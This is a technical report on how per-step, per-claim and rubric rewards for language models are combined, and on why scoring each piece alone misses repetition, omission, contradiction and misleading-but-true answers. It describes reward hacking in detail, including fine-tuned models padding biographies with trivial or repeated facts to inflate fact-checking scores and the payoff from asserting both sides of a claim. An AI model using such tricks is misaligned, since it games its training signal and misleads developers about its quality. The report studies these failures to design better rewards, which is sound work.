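# Rewards summed over pieces of an answer: what scoring each piece alone fails to penalize

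## How an answer is split, scored and turned into a reward

Developers train language models partly by scoring the answers the models write and adjusting the models to make high-scoring answers more likely. They often split a long answer into pieces, such as the steps of a proof or the factual claims in a biography. A person, a program or another model scores each piece, and the developers combine the scores into one number. This makes long answers easier to grade and helps to locate errors. But every piece can pass even when the whole answer is poor because it repeats or contradicts itself, leaves out what the reader needed, or misleads with true statements.

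In this report, the local scorer is whatever scores one piece of an answer. The aggregation is the rule that combines the scores of the pieces into a single number, such as a sum, mean, minimum or product.

### Policies, rewards and selection

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from a numerical signal called the reward. The policy is the rule the system uses to choose what to do. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this kind of learning with a thermostat that at first switches the heater on and off at random. Over many rounds, it learns to heat the room when it is cold, because doing so earns reward. When a language model is trained this way, the model is the policy, the question is the situation it faces, and the whole answer usually counts as one action. The model writes one or more answers, the scoring procedure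 rates them, and an update makes the answers that scored well more likely. Developers commonly subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point.

Best-of-n selection uses the same scores without any training. The model writes n answers to one question, the scorer ranks them, and the user receives the top one. If the scorer is flawed, best-of-n can only pick a bad answer that the model happened to write, while reinforcement learning can make the model write such answers increasingly often.

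That outcome is called reward hacking. The measured reward rises, but the model does no better at what the reward was meant to measure. Lambert gives two examples from training on learned reward models. Some policies drift towards wordy, confident-sounding replies that score well but aren't helpful. Others repeat rare tokens (the word fragments a model builds text from) because a quirk of the reward model gives them high scores. This differs from ordinary overfitting, where a model memorizes its training examples and fails on new ones. A reward-hacking policy may score well on new questions too, because the fault is in the measure.

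### Scoring the steps of a solution

The simplest alternative to piecewise scoring is an outcome reward, which is one score for the finished answer. In mathematics it is often 1 if the final result is correct and 0 otherwise. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes this as a single coarse signal for a long chain of thought. A solution with sound algebra until a slip at the end gets the same 0 as one that is wrong throughout, and a solution that reaches the right number by bad reasoning gets a 1.

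A process reward model (PRM) scores each step instead. Write x for the question and s₁, s₂, …, s_K for the steps. For step i the PRM estimates

r(sᵢ | x, s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁),

the probability that the step is correct, given the question and the steps before it. Developers can use the scores to rank finished solutions in best-of-n selection, or as rewards in reinforcement learning.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to competition-style mathematics problems for *Let's Verify Step by Step*, the standard reference. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral. A positive step had to be acceptable and also move the solution forward. A neutral step could be subtly misleading, or technically valid but a poor idea. When the team combined step scores into a score for the whole solution, it counted neutral as positive, which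 did slightly better in its tests than the alternatives. The combined score therefore doesn't distinguish a step that advances the solution from one that is merely unobjectionable. In an early phase of the work, labellers had already seen many solutions get stuck in long runs of neutral steps that sounded reasonable but made almost no progress.

Lightman and colleagues scored each solution by multiplying its step scores, treating the product as the probability that every step is correct. They also tried using the lowest step score. The product is slightly biased against long solutions. Ten steps at 0.95 each give about 0.60, and twenty give about 0.36. Lambert lists other options in use, including the mean step score and a weighted sum that favours later steps. In reinforcement learning, a developer can also give each step's score as a reward when the step is completed, so the policy in effect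 maximizes a sum.

PRMs are trained models and make errors. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a policy optimized directly against a PRM can exploit systematic artifacts in the PRM's scores.

### Scoring the claims in a text

Biographies and encyclopedic answers have no final result to check, and their sentences tend to mix truth with error. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found an average of 4.4 separate pieces of information per sentence in ChatGPT's biographies, and 40% of those sentences contained both supported and unsupported information. A verdict per sentence would therefore be too blunt. Their remedy set the pattern now known as decompose-then-verify. A language model breaks the text into short statements that each carry one piece of information. A checker then compares each statement with a source, in this case Wikipedia. If T is the number of claims and S the number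 that the source supports, then

factual precision = S / T.

Min and colleagues scored a model by averaging this fraction over all the prompts it did not decline to answer.

The definition rests on three stated assumptions: whether the source supports a claim is beyond debate, every claim matters equally, and the pieces of information in the source neither conflict nor overlap. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps the formula and all three assumptions. Equal weight matters most here, because a person's birthplace and the crime that made them famous each count as one claim. Min and colleagues also point out that a model can raise its score by writing less, because the formula measures only precision.

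SAFE, a method that Wei and colleagues published in 2024, checks claims against Google Search results and adds a measure of quantity. It sets a number K of supported claims that a full answer should contain and combines two quantities:

precision P = S / T, recall R = min(1, S / K), F1@K = 2PR / (P + R),

with a score of 0 when S is 0. Suppose K is 16. An answer with ten claims, eight of them supported, has a precision of 0.8, a recall of 0.5 and an F1@K of about 0.62. An answer with two claims, both supported, has perfect precision, a recall of 0.125 and an F1@K of about 0.22. Under factual precision alone the two-claim answer would win, 1.0 to 0.8. "Recall" is a generous word for R, though. It counts how many supported claims the answer contains, with no list of the claims that ought to be there.

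*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) keeps F1@K, sets K to the median number of claims in the responses collected for each kind of task, and changes what counts as a claim. FActScore and SAFE extract everything, including opinions and figures of speech, which then count against the answer when no source supports them. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, meaning descriptions of a single event or state with the details of time and place needed to identify it. It skips advice, fiction and opinion. On the paper's test prompts, biographies yielded about two such claims per sentence and short stories almost none.

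The score therefore depends on how the answer is split. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) applied several splitting methods to the same machine-written biographies. The number of extracted claims that the original sentences supported ranged from 20 to 42 per biography, depending on the method, and the FActScores of the unchanged texts varied too. One of their example sentences, which calls Charles Babbage "a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic", shows why. Splitting it into four claims gives two true ones (mathematician, philosopher) and two false ones (French, food critic), for a precision of 50%. Splitting it into "a French mathematician" and "a philosopher and food critic" gives two false claims, for a precision of zero.

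### Scoring against a checklist

Step scores and claim scores start from what the answer contains, while a rubric reward starts from a list of criteria written for the question, usually by another language model. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. Its ten criteria include "exactly five distinct artifacts", a different culture and period for each, clear organization, and no redundancy. A prompt for writing science rubrics, also in Lambert's book, specifies 7 to 20 criteria per question, with weights from 1 to 5 for desirable features and −1 or −2 for common mistakes.

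A judge, again normally a language model, then decides for each criterion whether the answer meets it. Write sᵢ = 1 if it does and 0 if it does not, and wᵢ for the weight. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of rubric rewards in medicine and other fields, gives the usual formula:

R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ) / (sum of the positive weights),

cut off below at 0 and above at 1. An answer that meets every desirable criterion and triggers no penalty gets exactly 1. Penalties can push the fraction below zero, hence the cut-off.

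In this scheme, each piece is a verdict on one criterion, and every criterion gets a verdict even if the answer doesn't address it. If a criterion asks for a warning and the answer gives none, the score drops. Claim-checking doesn't penalize such omissions, because it only checks claims the answer makes. However, a weighted sum lets an answer make up for failing one criterion with points from others. For that reason, some developers use other aggregations, such as counting a group of criteria only if the answer meets all of them, or having the judge read the whole checklist and return a single score.

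### What each scorer has in front of it

A local scorer is context-blind when its score for a piece does not depend on some or all of the other pieces. The scorers described so far differ a good deal in how context-blind they are.

FActScore's automatic checker judges each claim almost entirely alone. It receives a few retrieved passages, one claim, and the words "True or False?", but not the user's question or the other claims. Splitting can also separate a pronoun from the name it refers to. Song and colleagues found that FActScore's splitter produced "His notable film credits include The Game" from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, without identifying him in the claim. Their own splitter reads up to three sentences before the sentence it is splitting and one after it, so that each claim can stand alone. This context helps word the claim, but the checker still receives only that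 claim and its search results.

A typical PRM scores each step using the question and everything up to the end of that step. Language models process text from left to right, so the score at the end of step 4 cannot reflect anything in step 5, even when the developer feeds in the whole solution at once. The PRM could mark down a step that repeats or contradicts an earlier one, but it cannot mark down the earlier step when a later one reveals a mistake in it. Whether it penalizes repetition or contradiction at all depends on its training labels. If the labels treat redundant steps as acceptable, the PRM is not trained to lower the score for repetition, even though the repeated text is in its input.

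Some PRMs avoid the left-to-right limit by reading the whole solution before they score any step. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains models that take the question and the complete solution, then write a verdict on each step, followed by one on the final answer. Their output is still a list of step scores, but very little context is missing when they judge each step.

A rubric judge reads the entire answer but scores each criterion separately. It can award the point for mentioning rest and fluids even if the same answer failed the criterion about calling an ambulance. Because it reads the entire answer, it can also score criteria that apply to the whole, such as organization and redundancy in the museum rubric.

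The degree of context-blindness depends on at least two things, the input the scorer receives and how its training or instructions lead it to use that input.

### One question and five answers

A single example will serve for comparing these schemes. A user writes: "I take warfarin; can I take ibuprofen for my back?" Warfarin is a drug that slows blood clotting. Ibuprofen is a common painkiller that interferes with platelets, the blood cells that start a clot, and can injure the lining of the stomach. A sound short answer splits into five claims:

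1. A person who takes warfarin should not take ibuprofen unless a doctor or pharmacist has agreed to it.
2. Taking the two together raises the risk of serious bleeding, especially in the stomach and gut.
3. Paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) is usually the safer painkiller for someone on warfarin.
4. Several days of regular paracetamol can strengthen warfarin's effect, so the clinic that monitors the warfarin should know about it.
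5. Black stools or vomited blood are signs of internal bleeding and call for urgent medical help.

The other four answers each have one main fault.

| Answer | What it contains | Number of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Claims 1 to 5 | 5 |
| Repetitive | Claims 1 to 5, then claim 2 five more times in fresh words ("the combination makes bleeding more likely", "people on both drugs have more stomach bleeds", and so on) | 10 |
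| Incomplete | Claims 3 and 4 only; ibuprofen never comes up | 2 |
| Self-contradictory | Claims 1 to 5, then "For your back, you can take ibuprofen at the dose on the packet for a few days" | 6 |
| Misleading though true | Ibuprofen relieves back pain. Pharmacies sell it without a prescription. Most people who take it for a few days have no serious side effects. Doctors sometimes allow it alongside warfarin. Paracetamol on its own does little for low back pain. | 5 |

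The last answer contains no false sentence, and a reader could easily come away thinking that the ibuprofen is fine.

Two statements that contradict each other cannot both be correct, so a perfect checker would fail one of them. But splitting the self-contradictory answer can remove the contradiction before the checker sees it. The answer's final sentence is wrong for this user, though as a general statement about adults with back pain it matches the directions on the packet. If the splitter turns it into "adults can take ibuprofen for back pain for a few days", the claim leaves out the warfarin and passes, even though the checker has made no mistake.

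Claim 1 raises a different difficulty, because it is the reply to the question and it is also advice. A splitter that follows VeriScore's rule and skips advice may leave it out, so that the checker receives only the background claims. With a rubric, claim 1 counts only if the rubric's writer included a criterion such as "tells the user not to take ibuprofen without medical agreement". How much it counts depends on the weight of that criterion relative to the ones for paracetamol and the warning signs.

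## What a sum of separate scores can and cannot express

If a context-blind scorer rates each piece of an answer and the reward is the sum of its scores, adding a given piece changes the reward by the same amount whatever the answer already contains. Most of the limitations of a summed reward follow from this.

### Interactions between pieces

Write S for the set of pieces in an answer, f(x) for the score of piece x, and R(S) for the reward. An empty answer gets R(∅) = 0. If R is the sum of the scores and x is not yet in S, then

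R(S ∪ {x}) − R(S) = f(x).

S does not appear on the right-hand side, so the sixth statement of the bleeding risk in the repetitive warfarin answer earns as much as the first if the scorer rates the two wordings equally.

Now let V(S) be what the answer is really worth to the reader. The interaction between two pieces is

I(x, y) = V({x, y}) − V({x}) − V({y}) + V(∅).

The quantity V({x, y}) − V({x}) − V({y}) + V(∅) is positive if pieces x and y are worth more together than separately, negative if they are worth less, and zero if each contributes the same with or without the other. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) takes this quantity from cooperative game theory, where the pieces are players and V is what a team of them can earn. If V is replaced by R, the sum of the pieces' separate scores f, the quantity becomes f(x) + f(y) − f(x) − f(y) + 0,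 which is always zero. It is still zero when other pieces are already present.

The same work splits any V defined on sets uniquely into one term for each group of pieces. A group's term is the value that appears only when every piece in the group is present. Five claims form 31 non-empty groups. A sum of separate scores can match the terms for the five single claims, but it sets the other 26 to zero.

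### The interaction that each fault needs

Suppose the bleeding warning (claim 2) is worth 3 points to the reader. A paraphrase of it would also be worth 3 on its own, but the two together are still worth 3. Their interaction is 3 − 3 − 3 + 0 = −3, and a score can only account for redundancy if it includes negative interactions like this one.

Contradiction also produces a negative interaction when either statement would have been useful alone. "Take the tablet with food" and "take the tablet on an empty stomach" might each be worth 1 point. A patient who reads both has no usable instruction, so the pair is worth 0 and the interaction is −2. If one of the statements is harmful in itself, a sum of separate scores can penalize the part of the damage that comes from that statement alone.

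Some steps have value only together. To prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n, one can treat even n and odd n separately. Neither case proves the claim by itself, so each has a value of 0 alone, while the two together have a value of 1, which makes the interaction +1.

It is harder to say whether a sum can penalize omission, because the missing piece isn't there to be scored. An answer without claim 1 loses that claim's points, but any other passing claim with the same score makes up the loss. Giving claim 1 a very high score would help if it were worth the same in every answer, but the harm done by leaving out this warning depends on what else the answer contains. Consider the true sentence "Doctors sometimes allow ibuprofen alongside warfarin". Alone it might be worth −2, because it encourages a risky choice. Next to claim 1, which is worth 4, it might add 1, because the reader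 learns that asking a doctor has a point. Together they are worth 5, so the interaction is 5 − (−2) − 4 + 0 = +3.

No function of the set S, additive or not, can penalize an answer for misleading order. An answer that opens with claim 1 and one that puts it after four reassuring sentences can contain the same pieces, in which case every function of S gives them the same value. Only a function of the sequence can score them differently.

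### Two older theories of when adding works

Economists studied the same problem for preferences over bundles of goods. Their central result is that, with three or more attributes, a sum of separate values can represent someone's preferences if and only if the attributes are mutually preferentially independent (Smith and Dyer, *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, 2021). This means that the person's preferences among the levels of any group of attributes do not depend on the levels of the others. The result goes back to Debreu's *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960), and Keeney and Raiffa made it a standard tool of decision analysis in their 1976 textbook.

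The sentence about doctors breaks this condition because it improves the answer when claim 1 is present and worsens it when claim 1 is absent. No choice of weights can therefore make a sum rank all four versions correctly.

Ranking options requires less than measuring their value, though, and Smith and Dyer's main point is about that difference. Scoring attributes one at a time and then adding the scores also assumes difference independence, which means that an improvement in one attribute is worth the same amount whatever the others are. This is the zero-interaction condition again. In their example, the value of a life is its health quality, times the square root of its length, times a function of consumption. A product of positive numbers ranks options the same way as the sum of their logarithms, so an additive ranking exists. But an analyst who asks about health alone, on a scale from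 0.2 to 1, will be told that the halfway point is 0.6, while on the correct additive scale it is about 0.45. Adding separately obtained scores can therefore rank the options wrongly even though a correct sum exists.

Summing rubric scores carries a similar risk. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that a judge can correctly separate met from unmet criteria and still have a larger gap between the met and unmet scores for some criteria than for others. If meeting one criterion raises the judge's raw score from 0.2 to 0.9 and meeting another raises it from 0.6 to 0.8, the first adds three and a half times as much to the sum, even with equal weights. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) points out that a flat sum over a rubric also treats the criteria as an unordered checklist and ignores dependencies among them.

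For redundancy, the relevant theory is that of submodular functions, which are functions with diminishing returns. Lin and Bilmes (2011), in *A Class of Submodular Functions for Document Summarization*, define F as submodular if, whenever set A lies inside set B and v is in neither,

F(A ∪ {v}) − F(A) ≥ F(B ∪ {v}) − F(B).

If the two sides are always equal, F is a constant plus a sum of separate scores. A simple submodular measure credits each concept in a summary once, however many sentences mention it. Lin and Bilmes propose a softer version. They group similar sentences into clusters, take the square root of each cluster's total score, and add the roots. Suppose a summary contains one sentence, with score 4. Adding a sentence with score 9 from the same cluster brings the total to √13, about 3.6. Adding one with score 4 from a new cluster brings it to √4 + √4 = 4, so the lower-scoring sentence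 raises the total more because it covers something new.

This approach does not carry over directly to training rewards. Six versions of claim 2, scored 1 each, still earn √6, or about 2.4, where one version earns 1. Crediting each concept only once would remove the gain but would not make the repetitive answer score below the sound one. Lin and Bilmes could accept the lack of a penalty because their summaries had a fixed length limit, so a repeated sentence took space that another could have used. A policy with no length limit can repeat a claim without leaving anything out. Submodular functions also rule out positive interactions, so they cannot represent the two halves of the proof being worth more together than separately.

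### The warfarin answers under four rules

Suppose the checker makes no mistakes and gives 1 to a claim that is true as worded and 0 to one that is false. The self-contradictory answer has two rows because its last claim scores 0 if the splitter keeps the mention of warfarin and 1 if the splitter drops it. The final column replaces each 1 with 0.9, as a cautious scorer might.

| Answer | Claims passed | Sum | Mean | Minimum | Product | Product, passes at 0.9 |
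|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.59 |
| Repetitive | 10 of 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.35 |
| Incomplete | 2 of 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Self-contradictory, last claim passes | 6 of 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.53 |
| Self-contradictory, last claim fails | 5 of 6 | 5 | 0.83 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Misleading though true | 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.59 |

The sum ranks the repetitive answer highest and gives the sound answer the same score as the misleading one. The self-contradictory answer also ties with the sound one, even when the checker catches the bad claim, because a failed claim subtracts nothing from the total. The other three rules penalize that failure but otherwise give every answer full marks. When each claim scores 0.9, the product favors shorter answers, so it penalizes the repetitive answer but also ranks the incomplete answer above the sound one.

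### What a policy gains by adding a piece

Take an answer with n pieces and add one with score s.

- Under a sum, the reward changes by s, so any piece with a positive score pays. If failed claims score 0, a wild guess costs nothing and might earn a point. If each failed claim costs λ points, a guess with probability p of passing pays when p is above λ / (1 + λ).
- Under a mean, currently m, the reward changes by (s − m) / (n + 1). A piece pays if it scores above the current average. An answer with eight of ten claims supported rises from 0.80 to 0.82 by adding "ibuprofen is a medicine".
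- Under a minimum, the new reward is the smaller of the old minimum and s. An added piece never pays, while deleting the weakest piece often does.
- Under a product of scores between 0 and 1, each new piece multiplies the reward by s. It never pays either, and it costs something unless the scorer is certain.

Summing scores predictably leads to longer answers. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that bonuses repeated at every step can favour longer runs or delay the end of a task. *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2026) describes the same incentive in step rewards, where long, plausible chains of reasoning can earn reward even if they end in a wrong answer. If the scores are averaged instead, a policy that can identify its safest claim does best by stating only that claim. With a minimum or a product,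 it also can't do better than stating that claim alone, unless something outside the rule rewards completeness.

These incentives apply when the policy chooses the pieces, such as claims or steps. In a rubric, the number of criteria is fixed, so the policy cannot drop one. A mean then ranks answers the same way as a sum, and both reward work on whichever criteria add the most weighted score for the least effort. A minimum rewards work only on the lowest-scoring criterion.

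The minimum and the product do produce interactions. Suppose the empty answer has a reward of 1 and two pieces score a and b, each between 0 and 1. The interaction is (1 − a)(1 − b) under a product, and 1 minus the larger of a and b under a minimum. Neither can be negative, and both are zero when either piece has a perfect score. Penalizing redundancy requires a negative interaction, so neither rule can do it. The interaction also depends only on a and b, so it is the same whether the second piece paraphrases the first or makes a new point with the same score.

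### When contradictory claims both earn credit

When two claims in an answer contradict each other, at least one is false, and a perfect checker will mark it false as long as each claim keeps the context that settles its truth. This is a reason to improve the scoring of individual claims. If the scores are combined by taking their minimum or product, the self-contradictory answer gets zero because it contains a false claim, without the checker detecting the contradiction.

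An answer that asserts both a claim and its negation is guaranteed to get one of them right. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an answer that says a coin lands heads and also lands tails. If the two halves are split and scored separately, the answer gets a factual precision of 50%. The paper's method selects which claims to check, and it can keep "the coin lands heads and tails" as one claim, which scores 0.

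Whether a policy gains by asserting both a claim and its negation depends on how the scores are combined. Suppose its best guess is right with probability q. If the scores are summed with no penalty for failed claims, the guess scores q on average and asserting both sides always scores 1, so the contradiction scores higher whenever the policy has any doubt. If each failed claim subtracts λ, asserting both sides scores 1 − λ and the guess averages q − λ(1 − q), so the contradiction scores higher only when q is below 1 / (1 + λ). A penalty of 1 point is enough to remove the advantage when there are two possibilities, because the better guess is then right at least half the time. If the score is instead the mean over claims, asserting both sides scores 0.5 and a single guess averages q, so the contradiction doesn't raise the average score, though it does remove the risk of a zero.

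Contradictory pieces can also both get full scores, for at least three reasons. Their truth may depend on context that the splitter removed, as in the warfarin answer. The sources may disagree, so a checker may find one page supporting the claim that a drug helps and, in a separate search, another supporting the claim that it doesn't. The pieces may also be advice, such as "Take it with food", which is neither true nor false. A scorer that checks whether an instruction is sensible may approve both that advice and its opposite.

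Graded scores add a difficulty even when the scorer makes no errors. In a lottery with 100 tickets and exactly one winner, the claim "Ticket 1 will lose" has a probability of 0.99, as does the same claim about every other ticket. An answer that makes all 100 claims certainly contains a false one, yet its minimum score is 0.99 and its sum is 99. Multiplying the scores gives a 0.37 chance that every claim is right, when the true chance is 0. When claims repeat each other, the product is too low instead. Ten paraphrases of a claim with probability 0.9 are all right together with probability 0.9, but their product is 0.35. The probabilities of separate claims don't determine the probability that all of them hold, so no formula that uses only those probabilities can be right in every case.

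### Blindness and aggregation are separate faults

The same argument covers every aggregation. Suppose a scorer evaluates each piece alone and gives answers A and B the same list of scores. Any function G that turns a list of scores into a reward must then give A and B the same reward, whether G is a sum, a minimum, or a neural network trained to combine the scores. The sound and misleading warfarin answers both score 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, so no G can give them different rewards. The repetitive answer has a longer list, so a G that penalizes length would lower its reward, but it would also lower the reward of every answer that makes ten different useful points.

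A sum of separate scores can still carry enough information to judge the whole answer if the scores identify the pieces. Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues (2019), in *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets*, recount a construction that gives every possible piece its own whole number c and the score 4 to the power −c. Written in base 4, the sum shows exactly which pieces are present, and a further function can assign any value to that set. These scores only identify the pieces and do not measure their quality. All the evaluation happens in the function that decodes the sum, which in effect takes the whole answer as its input. Wagstaff and colleagues also prove that this approach fails when the pieces are real numbers and small changes in them may cause only small changes in the result. Representing every function of M pieces then takes at least M numbers per piece, and one score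 per piece is not enough even to recover the largest piece.

Now keep the plain sum and change the scorer. Let Φ be the value of a partial answer, and score the k-th piece by the value it adds:

gₖ = Φ(first k pieces) − Φ(first k − 1 pieces).

When these scores are added, every intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and they cancel:

g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ = Φ(whole answer) − Φ(∅).

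This is a telescoping sum. If the empty answer is worth 0, the sum equals the value of the whole answer, whatever interactions Φ contains. Φ can even depend on order. If Φ counts distinct useful points, the repetitive answer earns 1 for each of its first five claims and 0 for each of the five paraphrases, for a total of 5. If the last sentence of the self-contradictory answer lowers its value from 5 to 1, that sentence scores −4.

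A sum can therefore express any reward for a whole answer, provided that each piece's score takes account of the earlier pieces. If two answers get the same scores, no aggregation can distinguish them. A poor aggregation can also produce a wrong result from good scores. In the even-and-odd proof, the first case adds 0 and the second adds 1. The sum is 1, which is correct for a complete proof, but the minimum and product are both 0.

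To use the identity, someone has to supply Φ, and a Φ that is right about finished answers is already a way to judge the whole answer. A piece's score also depends on its position as well as its merit, so whichever version of claim 2 comes first gets the full point. Averaging each piece's added value over all possible orders gives what game theorists call the Shapley value. This would give each of the six versions a sixth of a point and leave the total unchanged.

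### Potential-based reward shaping

Reinforcement learning researchers encountered the telescoping sum when they tried to speed up training with extra rewards for progress. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a learner for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. In Klassen's simplified version, every move loses 1 point and a move towards the goal gets a bonus of 3. A move towards the goal and a move back together gain 2 − 1 = 1 point, and the learner can repeat them indefinitely.

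Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found which bonuses are safe. Choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and for a move from state s to state s′ add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, moving back now costs the 3 points that moving forward earned, and a loop gains nothing.

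Their theorem is that adding F leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. Klassen's proof uses Q*(s, a), the best total reward obtainable after taking action a in state s. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

Q*(s, a) = expected value of [R + γ max Q*(s′, a′)],

where the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = expected value of [R + F(s, s′) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

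This is the Bellman equation for the task with the bonus, and Q* − Φ solves it. Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in state s, subtracting it does not change which action is best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy optimal in some task, unless one assumes more about the task.

For tasks that end, the potential must also be zero in every final state, a condition that *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) credits to Grześ (2017). With γ = 1, the bonuses telescope to Φ(end) − Φ(start). All answers to a question share the same start, so if Φ(end) is always 0, every answer receives the same total bonus and the original reward alone decides the ranking. This protects against a bad Φ, but it also prevents a good Φ from correcting the original reward, so if an outcome reward ignores repetition,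 shaping it this way leaves repetition unpunished. In practice, the guarantee may hold only approximately. *TACO* (2026), a method for training models to use tools, bases the form of its bonus on the theorem but claims no end-to-end guarantee, partly because it applies the bonus to whole attempts after normalizing within a group.

A developer can instead let Φ(end) count toward the reward. *Tev* (2026), which trains agents on long tasks, uses the differences in Φ as the reward itself and deliberately gives up policy invariance. Φ equals 1 exactly when the final check passes, so any successful attempt outscores any failed one. Among failed attempts, the ranking of partial progress depends only on Φ.

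## Repetition, omission, contradiction and misleading arrangement in fact-checked answers

Researchers have tested scores built from separately checked claims on texts with each of the four faults. In every test, most or all of the text's claims hold up when checked one by one. Ordinary language models produced some of these texts without being asked to write badly. Researchers damaged the others on purpose, so those tests show that a score can miss a fault but not how often the fault occurs.

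### Repetition

Massarelli, Petroni and colleagues gave the first warning, four years before FActScore, that a model could score well by repeating one supported sentence. In *How Decoding Strategies Affect the Verifiability of Generated Text* (2019), they prompted language models with the title and opening sentence of popular Wikipedia pages. An automatic fact-checker labelled each of the first five generated sentences as supported, refuted or unverifiable. To account for repetition, they computed each score a second time, treating sentences as repeats if they had the same label and rested on the same evidence.

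The study compared decoding strategies, the rules for choosing each next word from a model's probabilities. Sampling picks at random among the more likely words. Beam search looks for the most probable text overall, which tends to be repetitive. The fact-checker supported 25.5% of sentences produced with beam search, against 13.9% with a common form of sampling. When repeats counted only once, the figures were 11.9% and 11.4%, so nearly all of beam search's lead came from repetition. Wikipedia's own sentences scored 36.6% on both measures. Nobody had trained these models to satisfy the fact-checker. Their most probable text happened to be repetitive, and repeating a supported sentence raised the score.

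The share of supported sentences among those the checker could verify changed much less, from 84.5% to 81.6% for beam search. That share is an average, like factual precision, so repetition raises it only if the repeated claims are more likely to be supported than the rest of what the model writes.

A model can learn to do this. Jiang and colleagues asked a chatbot to state something obviously true about the footballer Adil Rami and repeat it in several paraphrases, and got sentences such as "is a player in a football league". They then trained models to write this way without being asked. For each of five people, they wrote two sample summaries, one made of trivial facts and the other repeating easy facts and listing alternatives for uncertain ones. They used these samples to collect more text in both styles, then fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct and the much older and weaker GPT-2 on it.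 Given an ordinary request for a biography, the fine-tuned models scored as follows, in percent. The "with Core" columns show the scores after the team's remedy.

| Biographies by | FActScore | FActScore with Core | SAFE | SAFE with Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, unaltered | 54.0 | 49.6 | 61.7 | 61.3 |
| Mistral, trained on trivial facts | 83.0 | 36.2 | 84.8 | 29.6 |
| Mistral, trained to repeat | 78.0 | 21.9 | 80.6 | 14.5 |
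| GPT-2, trained on trivial facts | 82.2 | 0.7 | 70.3 | 0.4 |
| GPT-2, trained to repeat | 35.4 | 5.4 | 36.0 | 4.4 |

Trivial sentences score slightly higher than repeated ones here, and writing them requires almost no knowledge. GPT-2 gets a far higher FActScore by writing empty sentences than Mistral gets by writing real biographies. Repetition worked badly for GPT-2, probably because, as Jiang and colleagues suggest, a model has to produce at least one correct fact about a person before it can repeat it.

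Their remedy, Core, sits between the splitter and the checker and decides which claims count. Let xᵢ be 1 if claim i counts and 0 if it does not, and let wᵢ be the claim's weight. Core solves an integer program, which is an optimization problem whose unknowns must be whole numbers:

maximize w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N,

subject to xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 whenever claim i entails claim j or claim j entails claim i.

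One claim entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. The constraint therefore stops Core from selecting two versions of one fact. Another constraint requires a set share of the selected claims to follow from their source sentences, because splitters sometimes add information that isn't in the text. The checker then verifies only the selected claims, and factual precision is the share of them that is supported.

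The weights deal with triviality. Core starts from a list H of statements that are true of nearly any subject in the domain, such as "this person exists" or "this person is famous", and sets

w(c) = −log P(c | H).

A claim that is certain given the obvious facts has a weight of 0. A claim with a probability of 0.5 has a weight of about 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a weight of about 4.6. A smaller language model estimates these probabilities by comparing the claim with each obvious fact, and Core keeps the lowest weight. Core also drops claims that an obvious fact entails.

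Suppose a biography makes four substantial claims and two are false, so its factual precision is 0.5. Adding six paraphrases of one of the true claims raises the precision to 8/10, or 0.8, and Core brings it back to 0.5. The weights also explain how Core handles the answer that says a coin lands both heads and tails. Each half has a probability of 0.5, so the two halves together weigh about 1.4. The compound claim is nearly impossible, so it weighs much more. Because it also entails each half, Core cannot count all three claims, and it keeps the compound claim, which is false.

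To test Core on mixed text, the team falsified about half the supported claims in good biographies and then appended trivial or repetitive sentences. With enough padding, the corrupted biographies got a higher FActScore than the originals, but this never happened with Core. On medical questions scored with SAFE, Core lowered the score of trivial answers from 83.6% to 4.2%, but it also lowered the score of ordinary answers from 83.4% to 71.3%.

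Entailment is also a strict test of whether two claims repeat each other. "People on both drugs have more stomach bleeds" and "people on both drugs have more nosebleeds" make much the same point to someone deciding whether to take ibuprofen, but neither entails the other, so both can count. When Core detects repeats, it drops them without a penalty, so the repetitive warfarin answer still gets the same score as the sound one.

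### Omission

Factual precision doesn't measure what an answer leaves out, and F1@K gives full recall for any K supported claims. With K set to 5, the sound answer to the warfarin question scores 1. If claim 1, the advice not to take ibuprofen, is replaced with "warfarin was first sold as a rat poison", F1@K is still 1 because the new claim is also true.

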